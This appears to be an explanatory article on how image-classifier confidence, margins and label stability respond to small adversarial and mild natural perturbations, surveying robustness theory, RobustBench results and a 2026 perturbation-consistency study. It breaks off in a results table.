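# How classifier confidence responds to small adversarial changes in the input

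## The quantities to be measured

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most current classifiers are neural networks that output both a class and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as the chance that the class is right. By altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, an attacker can lower the confidence in the right class or make the classifier choose a wrong one, sometimes with a higher confidence than the right one had. This matters wherever decisions depend on the confidence. Kalita and Singh's *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives the example of a radiology triage tool that acts on its own output for some scans and passes the others to a person. Language models pick each token (a word or piece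 of a word) from a scored list in much the same way, so most of the definitions below also apply to them.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear classifier and leave it readable. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), two groups developed gradient-based attacks on neural networks at about the same time in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), used gradients to alter inputs so that they evaded several widely used classifiers. Late in 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in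 deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they found changes of about 0.06 per pixel that reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hard for a person to read, still left 51% of them correctly classified. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Later papers, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), usually credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation. That is reasonable for deep networks, but Biggio and Roli object to dating the whole field from that work.

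In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small adversarial changes largely because they behave linearly. The earlier guess was that they are so nonlinear that they behave erratically between training examples. If a score is a linear function of *n* pixels, with weights of average magnitude *m*, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε*mn*. Each pixel moves by only ε, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels, and an image has thousands.

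### Logits, confidence and margins

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. That probability is the confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

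Two of those differences come up often. The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is never negative. The correct-answer margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The two margins are equal when the prediction is right, and the correct-answer margin is negative when the prediction is wrong.

Suppose a network sorts images into three classes and computes the logits (4.0, 3.0, 0.0) for an image whose correct class is the first. A small change to the image moves the logits to (3.4, 3.6, 0.0).

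| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4.0, 3.0, 0.0) | (3.4, 3.6, 0.0) | (−0.6, +0.6, 0.0) |
| Probabilities | (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) | (0.44, 0.54, 0.01) | (−0.28, +0.28, 0.00) |
| Predicted class | first | second | label flip |
| Top confidence | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.18 |
| Correct answer's probability | 0.72 | 0.44 | −0.28 |
| Logit margin | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Correct-answer margin | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

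The logit displacement is the vector of changes in the logits, here (−0.6, +0.6, 0.0). A label flip is any change in the predicted class that a perturbation causes.

Someone who logs only the top confidence and sees it fall from 0.72 to 0.54 may conclude that the network has become less sure of the same answer. Logits of (3.6, 3.4, 0.0), with the first class still on top, would also give a top confidence of 0.54. Worse, a perturbation that moved the logits to (3.0, 4.0, 0.0) would replace the right answer with a wrong one and leave the top confidence unchanged at 0.72. Kalita and Singh point out this defect in their own measure of confidence change, which compares the highest probability before and after the perturbation, regardless of which class has it.

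The size of the drop does not show whether the prediction flipped either. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an attack lowers the probability of "car" from 0.91 to 0.69. This drop is larger than the 0.18 in the table, but a softmax classifier would still predict "car" because 0.69 is more than half of the total probability. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues altered handwritten digits by up to 0.25 per pixel, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. Top confidence alone would have given almost no sign of these errors. Tracking the probability of a fixed class, either the correct one or the one originally predicted, and recording the predicted label as well avoids both problems.

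Margins are worth recording alongside probabilities because softmax flattens out near 1. With two classes, a one-third fall in the margin, from 12 to 8, lowers the confidence only from 0.999994 to 0.9997.

### The size of a change and the distance to the boundary

Researchers usually measure a change to an image with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attack-resistant models, describes these as the most studied settings. The perturbation budget is the largest change that a test allows, in a stated norm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, *VanillaBench* (2026) uses the leaderboard settings of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. On ImageNet, which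 has a thousand classes, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. Digital images store brightness in steps of 1/255, so 8/255 means eight steps.

Neither CIFAR-10 budget contains the other. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255, as the L-infinity budget allows, produces a change of L2 length 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. The L2 budget allows a single value to change by 0.5 if the others stay fixed, which is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A model can therefore be robust to changes within one budget but not the other.

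An adversarial perturbation is the change within the budget that makes the output as bad as possible by some stated measure. Another approach is to look for the smallest change that flips the label. The size of that change is the distance to the decision boundary, which consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Szegedy and colleagues took this second approach. For an image *x* and a chosen wrong label *l*, they looked for the change *r* with the smallest L2 norm such that the network assigns *x + r* to *l* and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard for a neural network, so they used an approximate search. Any flip that such a search finds gives only an upper limit on the distance, because a smaller change may exist.

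The margin and the distance both describe how close a prediction is to changing, the margin as a gap between outputs and the distance as a change to the input. How one converts to the other depends on how steeply the logits respond to changes in the input around that image. For the same reason, the near alternative, a wrong answer that a small change could put ahead of the correct one, is not always the runner-up. In the example above, the third class trails by 4.0, but it could overtake the correct class before the runner-up does if its logit rose steeply enough in some direction.

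### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure the departure from this, one sorts *n* predictions by confidence into *M* bins and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions $|B_m|$ in each bin:

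$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A bin that holds a fifth of the predictions, with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, contributes 0.02 to the expected calibration error. This measure describes groups, not individual predictions, and errors in opposite directions within one bin can cancel.

Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and reduced it to 1.3% with temperature scaling. This method divides all logits by one positive constant *T*, fitted on held-out data. The division preserves the order of the logits, so no predictions changed, but it does affect the size of a drop in confidence. In the three-class example, the adversarial change lowers the top confidence by 0.18 with the original logits but by 0.09 with *T* = 2, from 0.57 to 0.48, although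 the prediction flips in the same way. Raw drops in confidence and raw logit margins are therefore a poor basis for comparing two models whose logits have different scales.

A well-calibrated classifier can still make confident mistakes. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for such mistakes, so that poor calibration could not explain any it found.

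Ranking is a separate matter. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score puts a random positive case above a random negative one. At 0.5 the score does no better than chance, and below 0.5 it ranks the cases backwards. The tester has to state which cases count as positive: correct predictions as opposed to wrong ones, say, or clean inputs as opposed to attacked ones. In Kalita and Singh's tests on clean images, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.876, averaged over sixteen combinations of network and dataset, and temperature scaling left that figure at 0.876. (They describe the ranking as unchanged. With more than two classes it can shift a little, and on one of their four datasets the figure moves from 0.950 to 0.951.)

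### Four questions that people run together

Calling a prediction reliable may mean that it is correct, that its confidence is calibrated, that the answer survives small changes to the input, or that the confidence moves little under those changes. Kalita and Singh's data distinguish these properties. They applied six mild alterations to each image, such as JPEG compression and slight blurring, and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same.

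On a set of retinal scans, one network was right 62.9% of the time but kept its answer under 91.3% of the alterations. Rotating these tiny images by two degrees left them unchanged, so the fairer figure is the one for the other five alterations, about 90%. Many of the network's wrong answers were therefore stable. The pattern was reversed on CIFAR-10, where four networks were very well calibrated, with errors of around 0.01, but JPEG compression alone flipped 21.7% of their predictions. Another network, whose last layer had received only 50 training steps, was right 79.3% of the time and kept its answer under 90.9% of the alterations. Its confidence hardly changed under the alterations, but it averaged 0.255, far too low to be a useful estimate of its accuracy.

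Common definitions of robustness combine or omit some of these questions. The robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard counts a prediction only if it is still correct under attack, so errors on clean images and flips under attack both lower it. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) defines a successful defence as one in which the label stays the same, so a wrong prediction that doesn't change counts as a success. The paper also separates wrong predictions with high confidence from those with low confidence. It reports that, in a network trained on attacked images, confidence distinguished right from wrong predictions well for small perturbations, but that this broke down as the L-infinity budget approached 0.03, close to the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (0.031).

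### What each measurement requires

How much of this a tester can measure depends on what the model's owner exposes.

| Measurement | Needed from the model | Correct answer needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output labels | Yes |
| Label flips under a given change | Output labels | No |
| Calibration error | Top probability and label | Yes |
| Change in top confidence | Top probability | No |
| Change in the correct answer's probability | Probability of that class | Yes |
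| Logit margin | Two highest logits, or their probabilities | No |
| Correct-answer margin | Logits or probabilities of the correct class and the best wrong one | Yes |
| Logit displacement | All logits | No |
| Gradient estimate of the distance to the boundary | Logits and their gradients with respect to the input | No |

The margin can be calculated from probabilities instead of logits, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Rounding quickly makes this calculation inaccurate. The rounded probabilities 0.72 and 0.27 give a margin of 0.98 when the true value is 1.0, and if a service reports 1.00 and 0.00, the margin can't be calculated at all. Calculating the displacement requires the logits themselves, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

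Security researchers classify access by what an attacker knows. In Biggio and Roli's scheme, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the trained weights, and can compute gradients. A gray-box attacker typically knows the input features and the kind of model but lacks the weights, and so trains a substitute model to attack. A black-box attacker sends queries and sees only labels or confidence scores. Biggio and Roli add that even this attacker knows something, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what sort of images it was trained on. They reserve worst-case evaluation for the white-box setting. If a tester who sees only labels fails to find a flip, the prediction may be stable, or the search may have missed a flip that gradients would have revealed.

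## Choosing the perturbation: random or adversarial, and how large

A tester also has to choose how to change the input. Random changes of a fixed size show how often noise of that size flips the prediction. An adversarial search tests whether any change of that size can flip it. A classifier can do very well on random changes and still fail the adversarial test, and the gap tends to grow with the number of input values.

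### Random and adversarial changes of equal size

Suppose a classifier's margin is a linear function of 10,000 pixels. For one image, the margin is 1.0 and its gradient with respect to every pixel is 0.01. An attacker who lowers every pixel by 0.01 reduces the margin by 0.0001 per pixel, or 1.0 in total, which produces a tie.

If every pixel again changes by 0.01 but the sign of each change is random, about half of the changes raise the margin and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of 10,000 random steps of ±0.0001 has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The random change therefore moves the margin by about 0.01, which is less than the attacker's change by a factor of 100, the square root of the number of pixels. Yet both changes have a size of 0.01 in L-infinity and 1.0 in L2.

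At this size, a tie is 100 standard deviations away, so a tester could draw random signs indefinitely without seeing the prediction flip. Random signs would flip it 1% of the time only if every pixel moved by about 0.43, almost half the range from black to white.

If a random perturbation flips the prediction, its size is an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary. Finding no flips is much weaker evidence. If 1,000 random draws produce none, the tester can be 95% confident that this noise flips the prediction less than about 0.3% of the time. That bound is useful if the noise comes from a camera sensor, but it is almost no evidence that an attacker would fail to flip the prediction.

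The exact factor of 100 depends on the gradients being equal. If only 100 of the pixels affected the margin, the random signs would be weaker than the attack by a factor of 10. But with a fixed L2 length and a random direction, the factor is √*d* for any linear classifier with *d* inputs, no matter how unequal its weights are.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a precise version of this for two-class linear classifiers. They defined tolerance to random noise as the largest L2 length at which at most a given share of random changes flip the label. If that share is 1%, their bounds put the average tolerance between 0.31√*d* and 1.07√*d* times the average distance to the boundary. They also measured the gap on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars, each rescaled to an L2 length of 1. For a linear support vector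 machine, an older type of classifier, the smallest changes they found that flipped the label had an average length of 0.04, whereas the classifier tolerated random noise of length 0.94, nearly as long as the image. The ratio is about 23, within the theorem's range of 17 to 59 for 3,072 pixel values.

The relationship can also hold for nonlinear classifiers such as neural networks if the decision boundary is flat enough. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this in *Robustness of classifiers*. For a single random direction, the proof requires the boundary to curve so gently that balls with a radius of at least 5*d* times the distance to the boundary fit against it on both sides. On CIFAR-10, that radius is more than 15,000 times the distance. This condition would be hard to verify for a deep network, but they report that their estimates closely matched the behaviour of several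 such networks.

They also studied an attacker who can search for the worst change, but only within *m* randomly chosen dimensions out of *d*. The smallest change that flips the classification is then about √(*d*/*m*) times the distance to the boundary. With 1% of the dimensions, or 100 in the 10,000-pixel example, the attacker needs a change only about ten times the minimum. Restricting an attacker this severely therefore protects the classifier less than one might expect.

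### Theoretical limits on robustness

The 2015 paper also contains a limit on how robust a linear classifier can be. For two equally common classes and a classifier with no constant term, the average distance to the boundary, $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, satisfies

$$\rho_{\text{adv}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2 + 2MR$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average images of the two classes, *M* is a limit on the L2 length of any image, and *R* is the classifier's error rate. Fawzi and colleagues call the distance between the average images the distinguishability of the classes. A linear classifier's average score over a class depends only on that class's average image. So if the two average images nearly coincide, a linear classifier that makes few errors must leave most images close to the boundary, however it was trained.

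In one example, small images each contain one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Images in the first class are also very slightly brighter throughout. A linear classifier can sort these images perfectly by total brightness, but an equally slight change in brightness then changes its classification. For images of 2 × 2 pixels, a quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line instead. It is just as accurate, and the images lie 0.71 from its decision boundary however small the difference in brightness.

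The limit is useful only when the error rate is low. In the airplane and car experiment, the distinguishability term was 0.06, but the linear classifier got 14.5% of its training images wrong, so the error term added at least 0.29. This made the limit several times larger than the measured distance of 0.04. For quadratic classifiers on these photographs, the limit was 0.87, which is too high to be informative for images of length 1. The paper derives no explicit limit for neural networks.

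Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit for every possible image classifier, trained or not. They consider all images of *n* × *n* pixels with *h* colour channels and a finite number of brightness levels, and any class that contains no more than half of those images. For such a class, fewer than a share *r* of the images can keep their label under every change of size

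$$\left(2 + n\sqrt{\tfrac{h}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{r}}\right)^{1/\max(p,\,1)}$$

in the norm *p*, where *p* = 0 means the number of values changed. The proof treats each image as a point linked to every image that differs from it in one value. In a network of links with this many dimensions, almost all of the points in any such class lie near its edge.

The consequences depend heavily on the norm. For 32 × 32 colour images with 256 brightness levels, changing 92 of the 3,072 values is enough to change the class of more than 99% of images. In L2, a second, tighter bound from the same paper gives a perturbation length of about 3.7, roughly seven times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. As *p* grows, the bound approaches 1, the full range from black to white, so it places no limit on robustness at 8/255 in L-infinity.

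Another reason not to read the title too literally is that the theorem counts every combination of pixel values, and nearly all of those look like static. Natural photographs are such a tiny fraction that a classifier could be robust on every one of them without contradicting the theorem. The changes may also be obvious. Dai and Gifford show a line drawing of a parachute that alters few pixels but that anyone would see on top of a photograph. They point out that the theorem also applies to a person labelling images, and that a vision system meant to match human judgment should change its answer when a parachute appears. They also show that a classifier that just adds up all the pixel values is as robust as their limit permits, apart from constant factors, though it is useless for recognising anything.

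*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) covers convolutional networks with random weights, as they are before training. The networks have two classes, a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step flips the network's answer. If most pixel values are well away from zero, the step has L2 length of order ‖*x*‖/√*d*, where ‖*x*‖ is the length of the image.

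The argument resembles the linear calculation. The output of such a network is probably at most a constant *a* in size, and its gradient at the image has length at least a constant *C*. Within a distance of 2*a*/*C*, the gradient changes by no more than *C*/3, so the slope stays above 2*C*/3. Following the gradient for that distance therefore moves the output by at least 4*a*/3, which is more than enough to change its sign. A single straight step is also enough, though this takes a little more work to prove.

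The theorem's scale, ‖*x*‖/√*d*, is the root-mean-square pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image where that value is 0.5, it happens to equal the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length would change each pixel by about 2/255, which a person probably wouldn't notice. But the theorem leaves out a constant factor that depends on the architecture, so it doesn't guarantee that a perturbation of that size can change the predicted class.

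| Result | Classifiers covered | What it establishes | Would a person notice the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues (2015) | Linear and some quadratic classifiers with two classes, however trained | An upper limit on average L2 distance, set by the data and the error rate | Hardly, for the linear digit classifier they tested |
| Fawzi and colleagues (2016) | Classifiers with nearly flat boundaries, trained or not | Random noise must be about √*d* times longer than the smallest flip | The theorem relates two sizes and fixes neither |
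| Dai and Gifford | All image classifiers, people included | Most possible images can change class within a norm-dependent size | Sometimes plainly, as with the parachute |
| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | Convolutional networks with random weights and smooth activations | One gradient step of order ‖*x*‖/√*d* probably flips the answer | Probably not, if the constant is near 1 |

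### How robust the best classifiers are

None of these theorems determines how well a trained deep network can do at the budgets researchers normally use, so researchers have to measure it. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run on every image. In November 2020, an early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) included an undefended network that classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones at 8/255. The best of the defended networks classified 65.87% of attacked images correctly.

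The best entries that *VanillaBench* found on the leaderboard in July 2026 are considerably better:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use MeanSparse, a method that Amini and colleagues apply to an already robust network. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these are the best results on RobustBench but not necessarily the best anywhere. The figures are also upper estimates, because a stronger attack could find flips that AutoAttack missed. For this reason, the benchmark's paper, *RobustBench*, invites attacks tailored to individual models.

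Making a classifier robust still lowers its accuracy on clean images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and the most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When *VanillaBench* compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary model of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate.

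Perfect accuracy on attacked images is not a sensible target. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They predicted from the trend in their results that larger networks and more data would bring slow gains up to a plateau near 90%. From a small study with human participants, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label (a picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like one). They estimated that matching people by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

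Both figures are uncertain, because the plateau is an extrapolation and the human study was small. Still, if the 10% is roughly right, perhaps 10 of the 26 percentage points their best network lost were not the network's mistakes.

### Recording the norm, budget and preprocessing

The choice of norm should depend on which changes worry the tester. L-infinity suits faint changes across the whole image, while L2 also permits larger changes to a few pixels. L1, the sum of the absolute changes, allows even more concentrated changes. An L1 budget of 10 lets an attacker turn ten values from black to white, or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by less than one brightness step each. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing framework, evaluates ten models from RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard at several budgets in all three norms. It argues that testing in a single norm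 can hide a model's worst failures. This is plausible for these models in particular, since a defence trained against one kind of change may not help with another.

Results at a single budget can also mislead. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for networks trained at several budgets on CIFAR-10. With the paper's own method, accuracy under AutoAttack was 76.14% at 2/255, 62.12% at 4/255 and 42.43% at 8/255. With a simpler method, which trains on images altered by one gradient step, accuracy was almost the same at 4/255 (61.58%) but 0.00% at 8/255. This failure did not show in the network's accuracy on clean images, which was still 84.89%.

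Accuracy under attack stops being informative when the budget is too large. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a network trained on attacked images scored 46.95% at 8/255, but the same training approach gave 11.48% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Reporting accuracy at several budgets, from very small ones up to the point where people start to disagree about the label, keeps the conclusions from depending on one arbitrary budget.

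The exact value of the budget matters too. Some RobustBench entries are marked as using 0.031 instead of 8/255, and *Auto-ART* treats the two as equal, but 0.031 is only 7.9 brightness steps. If the tester saves the altered image in 8-bit format and stays within this budget, each value can move by at most seven steps instead of eight.

Preprocessing causes much larger errors. Many classifiers subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the image becomes 32/255 in the processed input, so a tester who applies the budget after this step allows only a quarter of the intended change. Rescaling also affects the distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured in 2015, because they had rescaled every image to length 1. A CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has a length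 of about 28, so their distance of 0.04 would correspond to about 1.1 in the original image, more than twice the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A report should state the range of the pixel values, any resizing, cropping or compression, whether the change came before or after these steps, and whether the altered values had to stay within the valid range.

Finally, the tester has to check that the original label still fits the altered image. A norm only approximates what people notice, and both the parachute and the altered horse fall within limits that sound small. A reasonable check is to show people a random sample of the altered images that caused flips, without the original label or the model's answer, and ask them to classify each one. They should also label some unaltered images, since people make mistakes on small, blurry photographs anyway. The tester should ideally repeat the check for each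 model, because attacks on robust networks tend to mislead people more often. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Gaziv and colleagues that found this on ImageNet. Without the check, a tester may penalise the most robust models for changing their answer when a person would have changed it too.

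## Testing confidence with mild, non-adversarial changes

Images also change when nobody is trying to fool a classifier, because cameras add noise and software compresses files. A tester can imitate such changes, run the altered copies through the network, and record how often the prediction flips and how far the confidence moves. It seems sensible to trust a prediction less if it flips when the image turns by two degrees. In an October 2026 preprint, Kalita and Singh tested whether stability under mild changes helps identify wrong predictions when the classifier's confidence is already known. Stability added almost nothing on clean images but helped on some kinds of noisy image.

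### The Decision Consistency Framework

Kalita and Singh's procedure, the Decision Consistency Framework, uses six altered copies of each image: one rotated by 2°, one 10% brighter, one with 10% more contrast, one with faint random noise, one slightly blurred, and one saved as a JPEG at quality 75. The network classifies the original and all six copies, which takes seven runs instead of one.

The tester then calculates three numbers. Label stability, *S*, is the share of copies that keep the original prediction. Confidence deviation, *D*, is the average absolute change in top confidence. The consistency score, *C*, is the average of *S* and 1 − *D*:

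$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_k = \hat y], \qquad D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}|c - c_k|, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

Here $\hat y$ and *c* are the predicted class and confidence for the original image, and $\hat y_k$ and $c_k$ are those for copy *k*. In the three-class example, suppose one copy changes the predicted class and lowers the top confidence from 0.72 to 0.54, while the other five keep the original class with a confidence of 0.70. Label stability is then 5/6, or 0.83. Confidence deviation is (0.18 + 5 × 0.02)/6, or 0.05, and the consistency score is 0.89.

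The equal weights are arbitrary, but changing them makes little difference. Even when Kalita and Singh chose the best weights using the test images themselves, the score's AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions rose by less than 0.001.

### Pixel distance is a poor guide to effect

Before using the scores, Kalita and Singh measured how strong each change was. The table shows the average L2 distance between the original and altered images, followed by the share of predictions that flipped, for four convolutional networks on three of their datasets.

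| Change | CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 / 9.8% | 50.9 / 5.2% | 0.0 / 0.0% |
| 10% brighter | 19.1 / 2.8% | 18.1 / 1.2% | 8.3 / 3.7% |
| Random noise | 2.6 / 6.1% | 2.6 / 2.0% | 2.6 / 21.9% |
| 10% more contrast | 7.6 / 2.5% | 8.0 / 1.1% | 5.4 / 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 / 9.1% | 7.6 / 2.5% | 6.1 / 14.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.3 / 21.7% | 7.5 / 3.2% | 0.6 / 2.3% |

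On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moves an image about half as far in L2 distance as brightening does but flips nearly eight times as many predictions. The same noise, at the same distance of 2.6, flips 2.0% of predictions on scenes and 21.9% on retinal scans. Matching L2 lengths therefore doesn't make different kinds of change comparable, and a stability score depends heavily on which changes it includes. Kalita and Singh ranked their models by average consistency using six changes and then using only one, and the two rankings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.44).

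The distances look so large next to the usual L2 budget of 0.5 because the networks received CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels. Enlarging an image sevenfold in each direction increases the L2 length of a change about seven times. At the original size, the brightness change has a length of roughly 2.7, which is still more than five times the usual budget, but it flips very few predictions. These changes are mild in that they leave the content recognisable.

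Kalita and Singh checked that claim by having a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) label 360 altered images and 60 originals. It gave all of them the original class. This is reassuring overall, but the check included only 20 images for each combination of change and dataset. For JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, 20 successes out of 20 are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The check also left out the retinal scans, and no people took part.

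### What a label flip implies about the logits

Whether a change flips a prediction depends on the lead of the predicted class and on how the logits move. Suppose a change flips the prediction from class *a* to class *b*. Before the change, *a* led *b* by at least the logit margin *m*, so *b*'s logit must have gained at least *m* on *a*'s. If Δ is the logit displacement, with entries Δ*ₐ* and Δ*_b* for the two classes, then

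$$m \;\le\; \Delta_b - \Delta_a \;\le\; |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

The third step holds because two numbers with a given sum of squares have the largest sum when they are equal. The last step holds because the full displacement also includes the changes in all the other logits. The label can therefore flip only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the logit displacement.

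In the three-class example, the margin is 1.0 and the displacement is (−0.6, +0.6, 0.0), which has a length of 0.85. Multiplying that length by √2 gives 1.2. The margin is smaller than 1.2, so a displacement of this length can change the prediction, and this one does. If the first class had led by 1.3, no displacement of this length could have changed the prediction.

The inequality works in only one direction. The displacement (+0.6, −0.6, 0.0) is just as long but widens the margin to 2.2. A displacement of (5, 5, 5) is ten times longer but changes no probability, because it raises every logit equally.

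A tester must run the altered copy through the classifier to measure its displacement, and that run also shows whether the prediction flipped. The inequality is therefore more useful for explaining the results that follow, although Kalita and Singh also use it to build a conformal certificate, a statistical guarantee against flips that requires only a new image's margin.

### When stability can add information

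Suppose a network computes the same logits, (4.0, 3.0, 0.0), for two images but classifies only one correctly. Confidence and margin are the same for both images, so they can't be used to identify the wrong prediction. If mild changes to the input tend to move the logits further for the misclassified image, its label will flip more often, and label stability will help identify the error. If the changes move both images' logits in the same way, any difference in how often the labels flip is due to chance.

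Kalita and Singh state this as a condition. Label stability and confidence deviation are functions of the clean logits *z* and the six displacements. If the displacements are independent of whether the prediction is correct, given *z*, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, S, D) = P(\text{correct} \mid z)$$

In that case, no score that combines the logits with *S* and *D* can rank predictions better than the best possible score from the logits alone. But softmax confidence may not be that best score, so extra runs might still improve on it.

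To test the condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin. Within each group that had enough right and wrong predictions, they checked whether a shorter average displacement indicated a correct prediction. Displacement was barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.515, and its AUROC was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability did slightly better, at 0.535. Adding both to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

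This is good evidence that the length of the displacement is a poor predictor of correctness. It only partly tests the condition, which also concerns the displacement's direction and all the logits. Two images can have the same margin but quite different logits for the remaining classes.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found something similar for a score that compares an image's internal features with those of training images. Restricting the comparison to training images from the predicted class improved error detection by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence. They didn't test stability under perturbation, but their result shows the same danger in judging a new reliability score by itself, because the score may mostly repeat information that confidence already provides.

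### Error detection on clean images

Kalita and Singh's main comparison covers 201 evaluations, three for each combination of model and dataset. Most runs used 1,000 images. The largest group consists of four convolutional networks with frozen ImageNet weights and a newly trained last layer, tested on four datasets. The other groups are vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, a mixed collection of 13 architectures, and ensembles that average the outputs of five last layers. The table shows how well each score separated correct from incorrect predictions, measured by AUROC.

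| Models | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| 13 mixed architectures | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Five-layer ensembles | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

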